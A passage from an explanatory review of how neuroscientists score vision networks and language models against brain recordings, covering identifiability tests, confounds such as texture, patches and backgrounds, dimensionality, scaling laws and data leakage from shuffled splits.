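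The scoring followed Brain-Score closely, with network units in place of neurons. The researchers showed the networks 3,200 images of computer-rendered objects, sampled 3,000 units from each target layer, and used ridge regression to predict those units' responses from each candidate's best layer. This test was much easier than any animal experiment. The target had no noise, and the correct architecture was always among the candidates. The researchers also estimated that the share of neurons electrodes reach would be equivalent to between 1 and 200 units per layer.

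For most target layers the correct architecture scored highest, but in several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S a wrong one did. In some other layers the correct architecture had no statistically significant advantage over at least one rival. CORnet-S sometimes predicted ResNet18 better than another ResNet18 did, and a scientist looking at those scores would wrongly conclude that the target had recurrent connections. ResNet18's layers do not share weights, so it does not qualify as a recurrent network unrolled in time, although some theorists regard networks like it that way. Han and colleagues point to similar reasoning about the brain in a 2019 study by Kar and colleagues, which argued for recurrence in the ventral stream partly because recurrent networks predicted its neurons better.

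CKA did better, giving the correct architecture the highest score for every target, although some wrong ones came close. The margin became clear when the researchers used all the target's units instead of 3,000, so recording from more neurons should help. fMRI already covers whole brain areas, but it measures voxels rather than individual units.

### The identifiability index

To compare conditions, Han and colleagues defined an identifiability index:

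$$\text{index} = \frac{q_{\text{right}} - \bar{q}_{\text{wrong}}}{q_{\text{right}} + \bar{q}_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the candidate with the target's architecture, and $\bar{q}_{\text{wrong}}$ is the mean score of the other candidates. If the correct candidate scores 0.80 and the wrong ones average 0.70, the index is 0.10 / 1.50 ≈ 0.07. An index of zero means the correct candidate scores no higher than the wrong ones do on average.

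The index uses the wrong candidates' average score, not their highest, so it can be positive even when the method picks the wrong model. Suppose the five wrong candidates score 0.82, 0.70, 0.66, 0.66 and 0.66. Their mean is 0.70, so the index is still 0.07, but the candidate that scores 0.82 beats the correct one.

The choice of images made a large difference. Rendered objects, ImageNet photographs and photographs collected from the web all gave a higher index than images of texture and noise, for every target. Brain-Score used texture and noise images for V1 and V2, but they were a poor test even for the early layers of a network, which researchers usually match to those areas. Part of the reason may be that the texture and noise set had only 135 images, while each of the others had 3,000 or more. Han and colleagues note that the same images had worked well in the experiment neuroscientists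 designed them for, which tested a specific hypothesis about how V2 differs from V1.

The index also rose with depth, so later layers were easier to identify. Web photographs worked at least as well as ImageNet photographs, even though every target had been trained on ImageNet. A researcher therefore doesn't need to know exactly which images the system under study learned from, as long as the test images are natural.

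### Looking for a type of network

No leaderboard contains an exact model of the brain. A more realistic aim is to find out what type of network the brain resembles, for example whether it does something like convolution or attention. Han and colleagues tested this on three targets, with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers as candidates. They excluded each target's own architecture from the candidates and used ImageNet photographs to give the method its best chance. The table shows the number of target layers for which the two types of candidate did not differ significantly.

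| Target | Type | Layers with no significant difference, CKA | Layers with no significant difference, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 7 | 1 |

Even where the averages differed, scores varied so much within each type that the two types overlapped in almost all layers. A study comparing one convolutional network with one transformer could easily reach the wrong conclusion, depending on which two were chosen.

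Han and colleagues also scored 15 trained networks, 11 convolutional and four transformers, on the platform's monkey recordings. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. The substitution tests make it plausible that the differences are this small because the method often cannot tell the networks apart. By themselves, the small differences could also mean that all the networks resemble the brain equally well or equally badly.

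V1 was the exception. Three VOneNets, whose first stage was built to reproduce known properties of V1 neurons, clearly outscored the rest. Here the score did pick out the more realistically designed models, in an area whose neurons researchers already understood well enough to imitate.

AlexNet predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet, or slightly better. The comparison is loose, because neurons and network units may not be equally easy to predict, but it suggests that the networks have little room to improve on this measure. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that such scores are close to the limit of what they can identify. They also mention a case from real recordings in which a high score was a poor guide to mechanism. When Chang and colleagues compared models of how IT responds to faces, the best predictor was a graphics model that aligns faces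 point by point, an operation with no obvious counterpart in neurons.

### The same test with human judgements

The substitution test above had no noise, but real data do. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added realistic noise, but for behaviour instead of brain recordings. They used a public collection of about 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three photographs from a set of 1,854 and picked the odd one out.

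For each of 20 networks, they took the activity $X$ of its last representational layer and fitted a matrix of weights $W$. The fitted similarity between every pair of photographs is

$$S = XWW^\top X^\top$$

and the probability of choosing photograph $a$ from the three photographs $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

$$p(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The more alike $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely $a$ is to be the odd one out. A higher temperature $T$ makes the choice more random. If $S_{bc}$ is 2 and the other two similarities are 1, the model chooses $a$ 58% of the time when $T = 1$ and 79% of the time when $T = 0.5$. Avitan and Golan adjusted $T$ until each model's choices varied as much as people's do. A person's choice matches the majority choice of other people only 67.8% of the time.

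The researchers then used each fitted model to generate artificial judgements. For all 20 networks, including the one that had produced the judgements, they fitted new weights from scratch and tested how well each network predicted further judgements from the same source. They counted how often the true source made the best predictions. Guessing would identify it 5% of the time.

The network that had produced the judgements ranked first less than 20% of the time with a few thousand judgements for fitting, less than half the time with 100,000, and still less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. The errors were systematic. One network, a version of OpenAI's CLIP trained to match images with captions, often ranked first when another network had produced the data. Four of the 20 networks ranked worse than second on average at predicting their own judgements.

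Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 dimensions so that networks with more units would not win just by having more weights to fit, but recovery did not improve. With 30 candidates, it fell to about 70%. Identifying only the source network's type was also hard. With 4.2 million judgements, the method identified the type of training 73.7% of the time and distinguished convolutional networks from transformers 70.3% of the time.

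The likely cause is the fitting, which adjusts every network towards the same human judgements. The networks that changed most were the ones whose judgements other networks predicted most easily. Without fitting, the method identified the source more reliably, but the networks predicted real human judgements much less well. A researcher who chooses the method with the best predictions will therefore tend to get one that is bad at telling models apart. With the most flexible fitting, several networks came close to the noise ceiling for real human data, and no network was significantly better than all the others.

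Avitan and Golan caution that their recovery rates do not carry over to neural data. Brain experiments record continuous measurements from many electrodes or voxels at once, whereas each judgement is a single choice among three options. The problem could be milder or more severe with brain recordings, and measuring it would require simulations with realistic neural noise.

### Near ties after fitting

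Human brain data show a similar effect of fitting. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) compared nine convolutional networks, with 8 to 201 layers, against fMRI recordings from 24 people who viewed 62 images. They used a form of RSA in which they could reweight the features of each layer and then the layers themselves, always testing on new images and new people. They also ran every network with random weights instead of trained ones. The table gives the average share of the explainable variance in human IT that the networks accounted for.

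| Network | Original features | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on object recognition | about 20% | 48% |

Before the features were reweighted, eight of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people differ from one another. After reweighting, the two networks in every pair were statistically equivalent by that standard. Neither a network's depth nor its accuracy at recognising objects predicted its final score. Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared design, a deep series of local nonlinear filters, matters more than their differences.

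The study had limited power to find differences because it used only 62 images, and the recordings varied so much across people that even an ideal model could have explained only about 16% of the total variance. But Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) also found near ties in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, which scored 47 vision models on brain recordings from people watching short videos. In most brain areas, several models effectively tied with the best one.

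The untrained networks are a useful baseline because they cannot recognise anything, so whatever they predict must come from the images and the basic layout of the network. Storrs and colleagues cite one study in which untrained networks did better than trained ones, and another in which the two predicted mouse visual cortex equally well. In their own data, though, untrained networks fitted to IT explained just under half as much variance as trained ones, so the score clearly responds to something that networks learn.

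### Rankings that depend on the method

When many models are nearly tied, small choices in the analysis can reorder them. Soni and colleagues (2024) found that the ranking of networks depends on the similarity measure, which Höfling and colleagues list among the main reasons to doubt such rankings. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) reports the same problem for recurrent networks and monkey recordings. The choice of measure changed which networks were closest to the data, and even whether the networks beat simple baselines made by altering the neural data.

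Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the measure. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, report a correlation of only 0.42 between networks' scores on two V1 benchmarks. If both benchmarks measured general similarity to V1, the correlation should be much higher.

Two V1 benchmarks may disagree because they test different properties of the same neurons. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) points out that RSA, measures of single-unit tuning and linear regression each preserve a different aspect of the activity, so they may rank models differently without any of them being wrong. If the benchmarks differ in this way, a high rank on one supports only a claim about the property it tests, and anyone who combines the results into a single list of the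 most brain-like networks needs to justify how they combine them.

Brain-Score combines them by averaging. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) examined 80 models with results on all 69 measures they considered. The average correlation between measures was only 0.198. Behavioural scores accounted for 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores for 33.33%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two kinds of score are correlated.) As on the first leaderboard, behavioural scores dominate because they vary more from one model to another. The two models ranked highest overall at the time were only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

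Ahlert and colleagues then tried two other ways of combining the same results. Putting every measure on a common scale before averaging gave a ranking that correlated at 0.92 with the original one. Averaging each model's ranks gave a correlation of only 0.47.

### Coarse differences

Defenders of the scores can answer that most of these tests require finer distinctions than their claim does. Cao and Yamins claim that networks and the ventral stream share a series of simple stages, not that the brain has the architecture of a particular network such as ResNet. Convolutional networks all have such stages, so on this view they should get nearly equal scores. The scores would still be useful if they could separate models that share the brain's general organization from models that don't.

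Some evidence suggests they can. Trained networks score higher than untrained ones in IT, and networks with a realistic first stage score higher than the others in V1. Even in the test by Han and colleagues, regression found the correct architecture for most layers. Avitan and Golan also cite Schütt and colleagues, who treated cortical areas as rival models and correctly identified them from realistic samples of fMRI and other recordings, using RSA without fitting.

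Comparisons between families of artificial networks support the same conclusion, although regression is the weakest of the common methods. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) rates each method by how closely it groups networks of the same family, using a silhouette score that is 1 for perfect grouping and 0 for none. RSA scores 0.56 and linear regression 0.13, and among the methods that fit a mapping, more flexible mappings group the networks less well. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, regression separates same-family pairs from different-family pairs by 2.09 standard deviations. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a same-family pair would outscore a different-family pair about 93% of the time. These comparisons use networks without noise, so they show what regression can do in good conditions.

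The defence is weaker for some differences that neuroscientists care about, such as whether a system uses recurrence, or attention instead of convolution. These are not fine details, and regression got both wrong in some layers. Cao and Yamins expect that a better model of the ventral stream will need feedback connections, and a method that can mistake a network without recurrence for one with it is a poor test of that. Avitan and Golan add that identifying the source in a simulation is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison, because in a real experiment the true model is not among the candidates.

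## What makes a vision model's score high?

Networks with quite different designs can get nearly the same score, so a high score must depend partly on something other than design. One possibility is a confound, a stimulus property that varies with the property of interest, so either could produce the prediction. The score also depends on how many independent features a layer has, the training images, and how much brain data the researchers have.

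### Shape and texture

Suppose a neuron in IT responds only to an object's shape, $s$, and a unit in a network responds only to its texture, $t$. In photographs the two go together, because things shaped like cats usually have fur and things shaped like cars usually have smooth paint. Scale both to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and let their correlation across the photographs be 0.9. The best linear prediction of the neuron is then

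$$\hat{y} = 0.9\,t, \qquad r = 0.9, \qquad r^2 = 0.81$$

The network predicts 81% of the neuron's variance without representing shape. Cross-validation on held-out photographs protects against fitting noise, but it does not reveal this confound because shape and texture are correlated in those photographs too.

Now suppose an experimenter makes images in which every shape appears equally often with every texture. The correlation between $s$ and $t$ drops to zero, and the network predicts none of the variance. A second network, which represents shape imprecisely and correlates with the neuron at 0.8, would predict the neuron's response equally well on both sets of images.

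| Network | Variance explained, photographs | Variance explained, shape and texture independent |
|---|---|---|
| Represents texture only | 81% | 0% |
| Represents shape imprecisely | 64% | 64% |

A leaderboard based on photographs would put the texture network first.

Bowers and colleagues call an experiment prediction-based if it scores a model over a varied set of stimuli without checking which features drive the score. They contrast this with a controlled experiment, which changes one property at a time to test a hypothesis. The images behind Brain-Score's main IT benchmark vary each object's size, position and orientation, but the platform averages over all the images, so the score does not show how a network handles any one of these changes.

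Networks pick up confounds of this kind. Many classify objects largely by texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. Bowers and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Malhotra and others added pixels to photographs in positions that correlated with the object's category. The networks learned to classify by the pixels instead of the objects, even when the clue was a single pixel that people could hardly see.

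### Networks that classify by patches

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network that relies on such a clue could still score as similar to the brain under RSA. Because RSA compares distances between stimuli, a confound has to reproduce the pattern of those distances to produce a high score. In one of their examples, one system represents how objects reflect light and another represents their overall shape. Light bulbs and glossy balloons are alike in both respects, while light bulbs and dogs differ in both, so the two systems produce similar tables of distances.

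For the main test, the researchers took the 3,200 object images from the monkey IT recordings and added a white five-by-five-pixel patch to each, in the same place for every image in a category. In one version, they chose the eight places so that categories far apart in monkey IT also had patches far apart in the image. They then trained networks from scratch on these images. The networks classified almost perfectly when the patch was present and about as well as guessing when it was absent, so they had learned nothing useful about the objects.

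With the patches present, these networks matched the RSA score of an ordinary network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. The score was significantly lower when the distances between patches were unrelated or inversely related to the distances in monkey IT.

This shows that a high RSA score is possible without any shared features, but the set-up was artificial. The researchers used the monkey data to position the patches, and the monkeys never saw any patches. The main comparison also used only 28 numbers, the average distances between eight categories, but the full table of image-by-image distances gave similar results.

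A further experiment addressed the objection that no natural confound would happen to line up with brain data. The researchers used human IT as the target and placed a single pixel in each image according to the ordinary hierarchy of the categories. The pixels for animate things were close together and far from those for inanimate things, and the pixels for faces were closer to each other than to those for bodies. Networks trained on these images again matched the ordinary network's RSA score, but networks trained with randomly placed pixels did not. Colour, texture and outline may follow the same hierarchy, since dogs look more like cats than like aeroplanes in many ways. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that such confounds are plausible in popular datasets, but acknowledge that they have not shown that confounds produced any published result.

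Regression scores appear to have the same weakness. Bowers and colleagues report unpublished work in which patch-trained networks predicted monkey IT responses much better when the test images contained the patches. The position of the patches made no difference, which makes sense because a patch identifies the category wherever it appears, and a regression can use the category to predict part of the response.

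### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

The choice of test images can also raise or lower the score for the same pair of systems. Dujmović and colleagues give an example with two simple systems, one that compares stimuli by the straight-line distance between them and one that compares them by their direction from the origin. If one group of stimuli lies around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1), the groups are far apart and in different directions, so the two systems agree closely. Moving the groups to (1, 1) and (8, 8) keeps them far apart but puts them in the same direction, so the agreement is low.

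Something similar may happen with real brains. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses to real-world and artificial objects. Some networks fully captured how early visual areas represent real-world objects, but none fully captured how higher areas represent them. For artificial objects, the networks fell short in both early and higher areas. Differences in architecture, training and recurrence did not change the result. Bowers and colleagues note that the networks included CORnet-S, which its makers had called the best current model of the ventral stream.

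Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam point out that people process familiar and artificial objects with the same neural circuits. A model of those circuits should therefore work for both. One explanation for the result with artificial objects is that photographs of familiar things contain correlations among shape, texture and category that artificial objects break. Another is that the networks had trained only on photographs, so they lacked suitable features for anything else. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a high score on familiar photographs may not carry over to new kinds of image. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) notes that researchers often fit and test the mapping on the same type of image, so the usual score does not measure how well a model carries over to other types.

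### Swapped backgrounds

Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a more direct test on the platform's own data in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*. They used the cases where the monkeys had seen an object in the same pose on several backgrounds. The original experimenters had chosen the backgrounds at random so that they would give no clue to the object's category.

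Malhotra and Bowers fitted the regression with Brain-Score's code, using the images with unusual poses and half of those with standard poses. They kept 168 pairs of images for testing. In the control condition, the network received the same image as the monkey. In the swap condition, it received the same object in the same pose on a different background. The swap reduced the variance explained by more than half for the four networks they tested. It would have made little difference if the score reflected only the object.

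Malhotra and Bowers caution that even the lower figure is not a corrected measure of object recognition. The object keeps its texture when the background changes, so the remaining prediction could still come from texture rather than shape.

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, reject the conclusion that backgrounds play too large a part in the score. They argue that this conclusion wrongly equates object recognition with processing categories alone. IT also carries information about properties unrelated to category, so a good model of IT should respond to them too. They also say the experiment lacks a baseline for how much the monkeys' own responses depend on the background.

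A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that a share $f$ of a neuron's repeatable variance comes from the object and the rest from the background, and that the two contributions add. Give a perfect copy of this neuron the same object on an unrelated background. The copy gets the object's contribution right and the background's wrong, so

$$r_{\text{swap}} = f, \qquad r_{\text{swap}}^2 = f^2$$

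A perfect copy of the neurons explains all their repeatable variance when it is given the same images. If the object accounts for 70% of that variance and the background for the other 30%, swapping the backgrounds in the copy's images reduces the explained share to 49%, so even a perfect model would lose more than half its score.

The best check would be to make the same swap between two monkeys. Both animals saw both images in each pair, so researchers could test how well one monkey's responses to an object on one background predict the other's responses to that object on a different background. If prediction accuracy fell as much as it did for the networks, the networks' sensitivity to backgrounds would be normal for IT. A much smaller drop would mean that Malhotra and Bowers had found a real difference between the networks and IT.

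Until then, both sides are partly right. A score on these images does not measure object recognition alone. But the drop does not show that the mechanisms differ, because a network that predicts IT partly from the background may be doing what IT does.

### The number of dimensions

Confounds are a property of the images. A layer can also score well because it carries many different features, whatever those features are. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, studied this through effective dimensionality, a measure of how many independent directions a layer's activity varies along. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component, the usual formula is

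$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Three components with equal variance give an effective dimensionality of 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, the effective dimensionality is 100 / 66 ≈ 1.5, because most of the activity lies along one direction. A layer with thousands of units can have a low effective dimensionality if its units tend to rise and fall together.

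The researchers measured 568 layers, mostly from ResNets trained on different tasks and images. Some of the networks were untrained. Layers with higher effective dimensionality predicted monkey IT better. This held when the researchers compared only layers at the same depth or only networks with the same type of training, and when they used RSA. They found a similar relationship in a human brain region that responds to objects and weaker ones in most other visual areas, but none in monkey V1.

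A model could score high without any special resemblance to the brain. Suppose that images vary in 100 independent ways and a brain area responds equally to 10 of them. A model that represents 5 of the 100, chosen at random, will on average predict 5% of the area's variance. A model that represents 80, also chosen at random, will on average predict 80%, given enough images to fit the weights. The second model scores higher only because it represents more of the ways images vary.

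Elmoznino and Bonner's simulations suggest that dimensionality matters most to a model's score when models already overlap somewhat with the brain and differ widely in how many dimensions they have. They also found that layers with more dimensions were better at learning 50 new object categories from 50 pictures each, so high dimensionality may be useful for vision as well as for raising scores. But they note that such layers should predict neural activity better even if the brain's own representation has few dimensions. A high score is therefore poor evidence that the brain's representation has as many dimensions as the model's.

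Conwell and colleagues found no such relationship across trained networks with very different designs. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that the measure means different things in different architectures, and that Conwell and colleagues calculated it less informatively, by mixing the variety of features with their variation across the image. The measure also assumes that directions with more variance matter more. *Representation Biases* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this, since how strongly a network represents a feature depends on factors such as how simple or common the feature is.

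Later work from the same laboratory suggests that a few dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different designs, tasks and training images. When they kept only the dimensions most widely shared with other networks, fewer than 10 per network, each network's representational similarity to human fMRI data hardly changed. The two results are compatible, since a layer with many dimensions is more likely to include those few.

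The later result helps explain why such different networks get similar scores, since they share the part that matches the brain. It fits Cao and Yamins's view that a hard task leads different systems to similar solutions. But the shared dimensions could also reflect regularities in natural images, including confounds, that any capable network picks up. Researchers would need to know what the dimensions represent to distinguish between these explanations.

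### The variety of training images

The images a network is trained on affect its score even when its design stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained most of their networks on ImageNet or on EcoSet, a collection of more than 1.5 million images of objects that matter to people. A curve fitted to these networks' scores closely predicted the scores of networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, scored below the curve, and training on handwritten digits barely improved the score.

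The same pattern appears in human brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or places. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021) compared ResNet-50 models trained on different sets of images. Models trained on broad collections predicted the fMRI responses better than one trained only on faces.

These results are evidence against the idea that any trained network will score high. A network that has learned to read digits has few features that help predict IT. But the results do not show that broad training gives a network the brain's way of recognising objects, because training on varied images also increases the number of features. Elmoznino and Bonner found higher effective dimensionality in networks trained on a wide range of images than in those trained only on indoor scenes, so the benefit of variety may come partly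 from dimensionality.

### Accuracy and scale

Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) found that the link between ImageNet accuracy and brain-predictivity score weakened above about 70% accuracy. Lindsey and Issa (2024) treat this as a reason to look beyond classification ability for principles that would bring models closer to the brain. Linsley and colleagues (2023) go further, arguing that performance-optimized networks are becoming worse models of inferotemporal cortex (IT).

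Comparisons of published networks cannot easily explain the change, because newer networks differ from older ones in size, design and training data all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf therefore trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions and scored them on Brain-Score's benchmarks. They fitted the following curves, where $C$ is training compute in units of $10^{13}$ operations and 1 is the highest possible score:

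$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

$$S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 31% of the remaining distance between the neural score and its limit of 0.48. The behavioural score rises more slowly relative to its limit, covering 13% of the remaining distance each time, but it can keep rising towards 1. If these trends hold beyond the range tested, which Gokce and Schrimpf warn they may not, larger networks will make errors increasingly like those of people and monkeys while their neural scores hardly change. Training without labels gave the same pattern.

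Extra compute raised scores for IT more than for V4, and for V4 more than for V1 and V2. Adding training images raised scores more than adding parameters did. The brain-inspired CORnet-S had an advantage when training data were scarce, but other designs caught up as the data increased. A brain-like design can therefore raise the score of a network with little training but make almost no difference after more training.

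The neural plateau might mean that all these networks lack something the brain has, such as feedback between areas, or it might come from the benchmark. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) found evidence for both. Scores levelled off with more training in all eight of their datasets, and the most accurate networks again differed little. But the number of brain responses used to fit the mapping had the largest effect. With the network unchanged, the score kept rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number. On four of the datasets, the fitted curves would reach a perfect score with unlimited data, although that is a long extrapolation.

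Changing the mapping also raised some scores. With separate linear regressions for each subject, the normalised score on one large set of monkey recordings was 0.801. It rose to 0.846 with an attention-based mapping that shares most of its weights across subjects, though the linear mapping did better on some other datasets. Training a network directly on brain data made less difference. One transformer's average score across the datasets rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

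Part of the gap between networks and the brain may close when researchers record responses to more images, so a plateau at 0.48 is not a fixed measure of that gap. For the same reason, a rise in the score need not mean that the network has become more like the brain. Gokce and colleagues state that better prediction alone does not establish a match in mechanism.

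## What do language models' brain scores reflect?

A language model is a network that learns to predict words from their context. Researchers score these models much as they score vision networks, using recordings from people who read or listen to text. They usually call the predictivity score a brain score. Confounds are especially hard to avoid in language because text unfolds in time. The topic, the position in the sentence and the pace of the words all change along with the meaning, and the recordings drift from minute to minute.

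### The case for shared prediction

The most influential result comes from Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), who compared 43 models in *The neural architecture of language*. The models ranged in complexity from static word embeddings, which give a word the same list of numbers wherever it appears, to transformers, whose activity for a word also depends on the words around it. The team scored every model on three existing datasets, using only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words.

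| Dataset | What people did | Recording | Noise ceiling | Normalised score of GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira | Read short passages, one sentence at a time | fMRI | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko | Read separate sentences, one word at a time | Electrocorticography (ECoG), with electrodes on the brain's surface | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank | Listened to stories of about five minutes | fMRI | 0.20 | 32% |

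GPT-2 XL, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, did best overall, but its near-perfect scores are relative to low ceilings. In the Pereira data, a normalised score of 100% means a correlation of 0.32, which explains about 10% of the variance. The ceiling for single-cell recordings in monkey IT is much higher, at about 0.82.

Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged over the datasets. The correlation was significant in the Pereira and Blank datasets but not in Fedorenko. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with the scores. Models with higher brain scores also better predicted how long 180 people took to read each word of a story. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that "predictive processing fundamentally shapes the language comprehension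 mechanisms" of the brain.

Their conclusion fits an older theory, predictive coding, in which the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its mistakes. Other results from the same period seemed to support the theory. Caucheteux and King (2022) also found that models that predicted words better predicted brain activity better. Goldstein and colleagues (2022) used a word's embedding to predict listeners' brain activity before they had heard the word. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (Caucheteux, Gramfort and King, 2023) proposed that the brain predicts over several timescales at once, and tested this on fMRI recordings from 304 people listening to short stories.

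Van der Velde (2022) raised an early objection in *Towards a neural architecture of language*. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so the regression might link a statistical summary of human meanings to the brain's own representation of those meanings. The model and the brain would then share information but could process it quite differently.

### Leakage through shuffled splits

A more basic problem was that the 2021 study used shuffled splits, which assign individual sentences, words or moments of a story to the training or test set regardless of when they occurred. Passages in the Pereira data have three or four sentences, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. fMRI signals change slowly, so neighbouring sentences produce similar responses partly because they are close in time.

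An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 20% of the variance in a voxel's responses is common to all four sentences of a passage, and the rest is independent noise. A model that can only tell which passage a sentence belongs to can predict the fourth response from the average of the other three. Its predictions correlate with the real responses at

$$r = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.2 + 0.8/3}} \approx 0.29$$

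With a ceiling of 0.32, that score would look nearly perfect. A contiguous split solves this by holding out whole passages, so the model has no training sentences from the test passage. Its correlation then falls to zero.

Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model of this kind and ran it on the three datasets. The model gives every time point its own feature and contains no words. It blurs the features within each passage, so that neighbouring sentences have similar features and sentences from different passages share none. With shuffled splits, it outscored GPT-2 XL in both Pereira experiments and accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in one and 62.7% in the other. On the Blank stories, it explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT-2 XL. The effect was smaller in the Fedorenko recordings,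 perhaps because ECoG drifts less than fMRI.

The type of split also changed which layers scored highest. In the Pereira data, GPT-2 XL's early and late layers did best with shuffled splits, while its middle layers did best with contiguous ones. The two sets of layer scores had correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments, so a researcher who chose layers using shuffled splits would have picked ones that scored poorly with contiguous splits. With contiguous splits, GPT-2 XL predicted the Blank data no better than chance.

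Some of what the wordless model predicts may be a response to the topic that sentences in the same passage share, rather than drift. A shuffled split cannot separate the effects of topic and drift, so a high score on such a split is poor evidence that a language model represents what the sentences mean.

A larger follow-up, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), examined how common shuffled splits were. It identified eight studies that used them, only one of which clearly said so. Nearly all of the eight used the three datasets from 2021. Of the 28 reviewed studies that used other data, only one had shuffled splits. The leak therefore undermines the 2021 results and several studies that followed them, but not the whole field.

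### How much simple features explain

GPT-2 XL still predicted the Pereira and Fedorenko data with contiguous splits. To find out what it was picking up, Feghhi and colleagues fitted regressions with simple features, with the language model, and with both together. The share of the language model's predictions that simple features account for is

$$\Omega = 1 - \frac{R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

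where $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in held-out responses. Suppose the language model explains 4% of the variance, simple features explain 3.6%, and the two together explain 4.4%. The language model then adds 0.8 points to the simple features, which is a fifth of its own 4%, so the simple features account for 80% of what it predicts.

The researchers started with the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage. They then added static word embeddings, then embeddings that distinguish the senses of a word (such as "mouse" the animal and "mouse" the computer device), and finally a representation of sentence structure. The table shows the results for the two Pereira experiments.

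| Features included so far | Share accounted for, experiment 1 | Share accounted for, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39% | 61% |
| + static word meanings | 81% | 90% |
| + word senses | 86% | 93% |
| + sentence structure | 90% | 98% |

The last row is weaker evidence against the language model than it looks. The researchers built the representation of sentence structure by averaging a language model's activity over 100 sentences with the same grammar, so it is not a simple alternative to the model. The static embeddings also came from a transformer, but replacing them with GloVe, an older method that uses no context, gave similar results.

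In the Fedorenko data, a word's position in its sentence accounted for 82% of the variance GPT-2 XL explained. These percentages are shares of a small total. GPT-2 XL explained only 3.2% and 3.7% of the variance in the two Pereira experiments.

Simple features also explain why untrained models can predict brain activity. In 2021, GPT-2 XL with random weights reached about 51% of the ceiling, averaged over the three datasets, and Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the transformer design itself resembles the brain. Feghhi and colleagues found that sentence length and position accounted for 98% of the untrained model's predictions in one Pereira experiment and 100% in the other. An untrained network's activity reflects both properties as a side effect of its design. One of its nonlinear steps gives each word's activity a slightly positive average, so the total over a sentence grows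 with the number of words. The network also adds a code for each word's position to its input, which makes sentences in the same place in a passage produce similar activity even when the code is random.

The simple features are not all confounds in the same sense. Sentence length tells us little about how people understand language, but word meaning is central to that understanding. If static embeddings account for most of a language model's score, the model and the brain may well share information about what words mean. But such a result weakens the claim that the score depends on how the model combines words in context.

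Word position is harder to interpret. Hadidi and colleagues note that activity at many of the Fedorenko electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, which earlier researchers had linked to building up the sentence's meaning. A feature that only counts words could predict this rise without building up meaning, and so could GPT-2 XL. Predicting the rise therefore doesn't show whether the model builds up meaning.

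These datasets may also be too small to show what context adds. The two Pereira experiments have 384 and 243 sentences, while a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 dimensions, so a regression may miss a weak contextual signal. Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between simple and complex features could be much larger in datasets with many hours of recordings from each person.

### Does the brain predict the next word?

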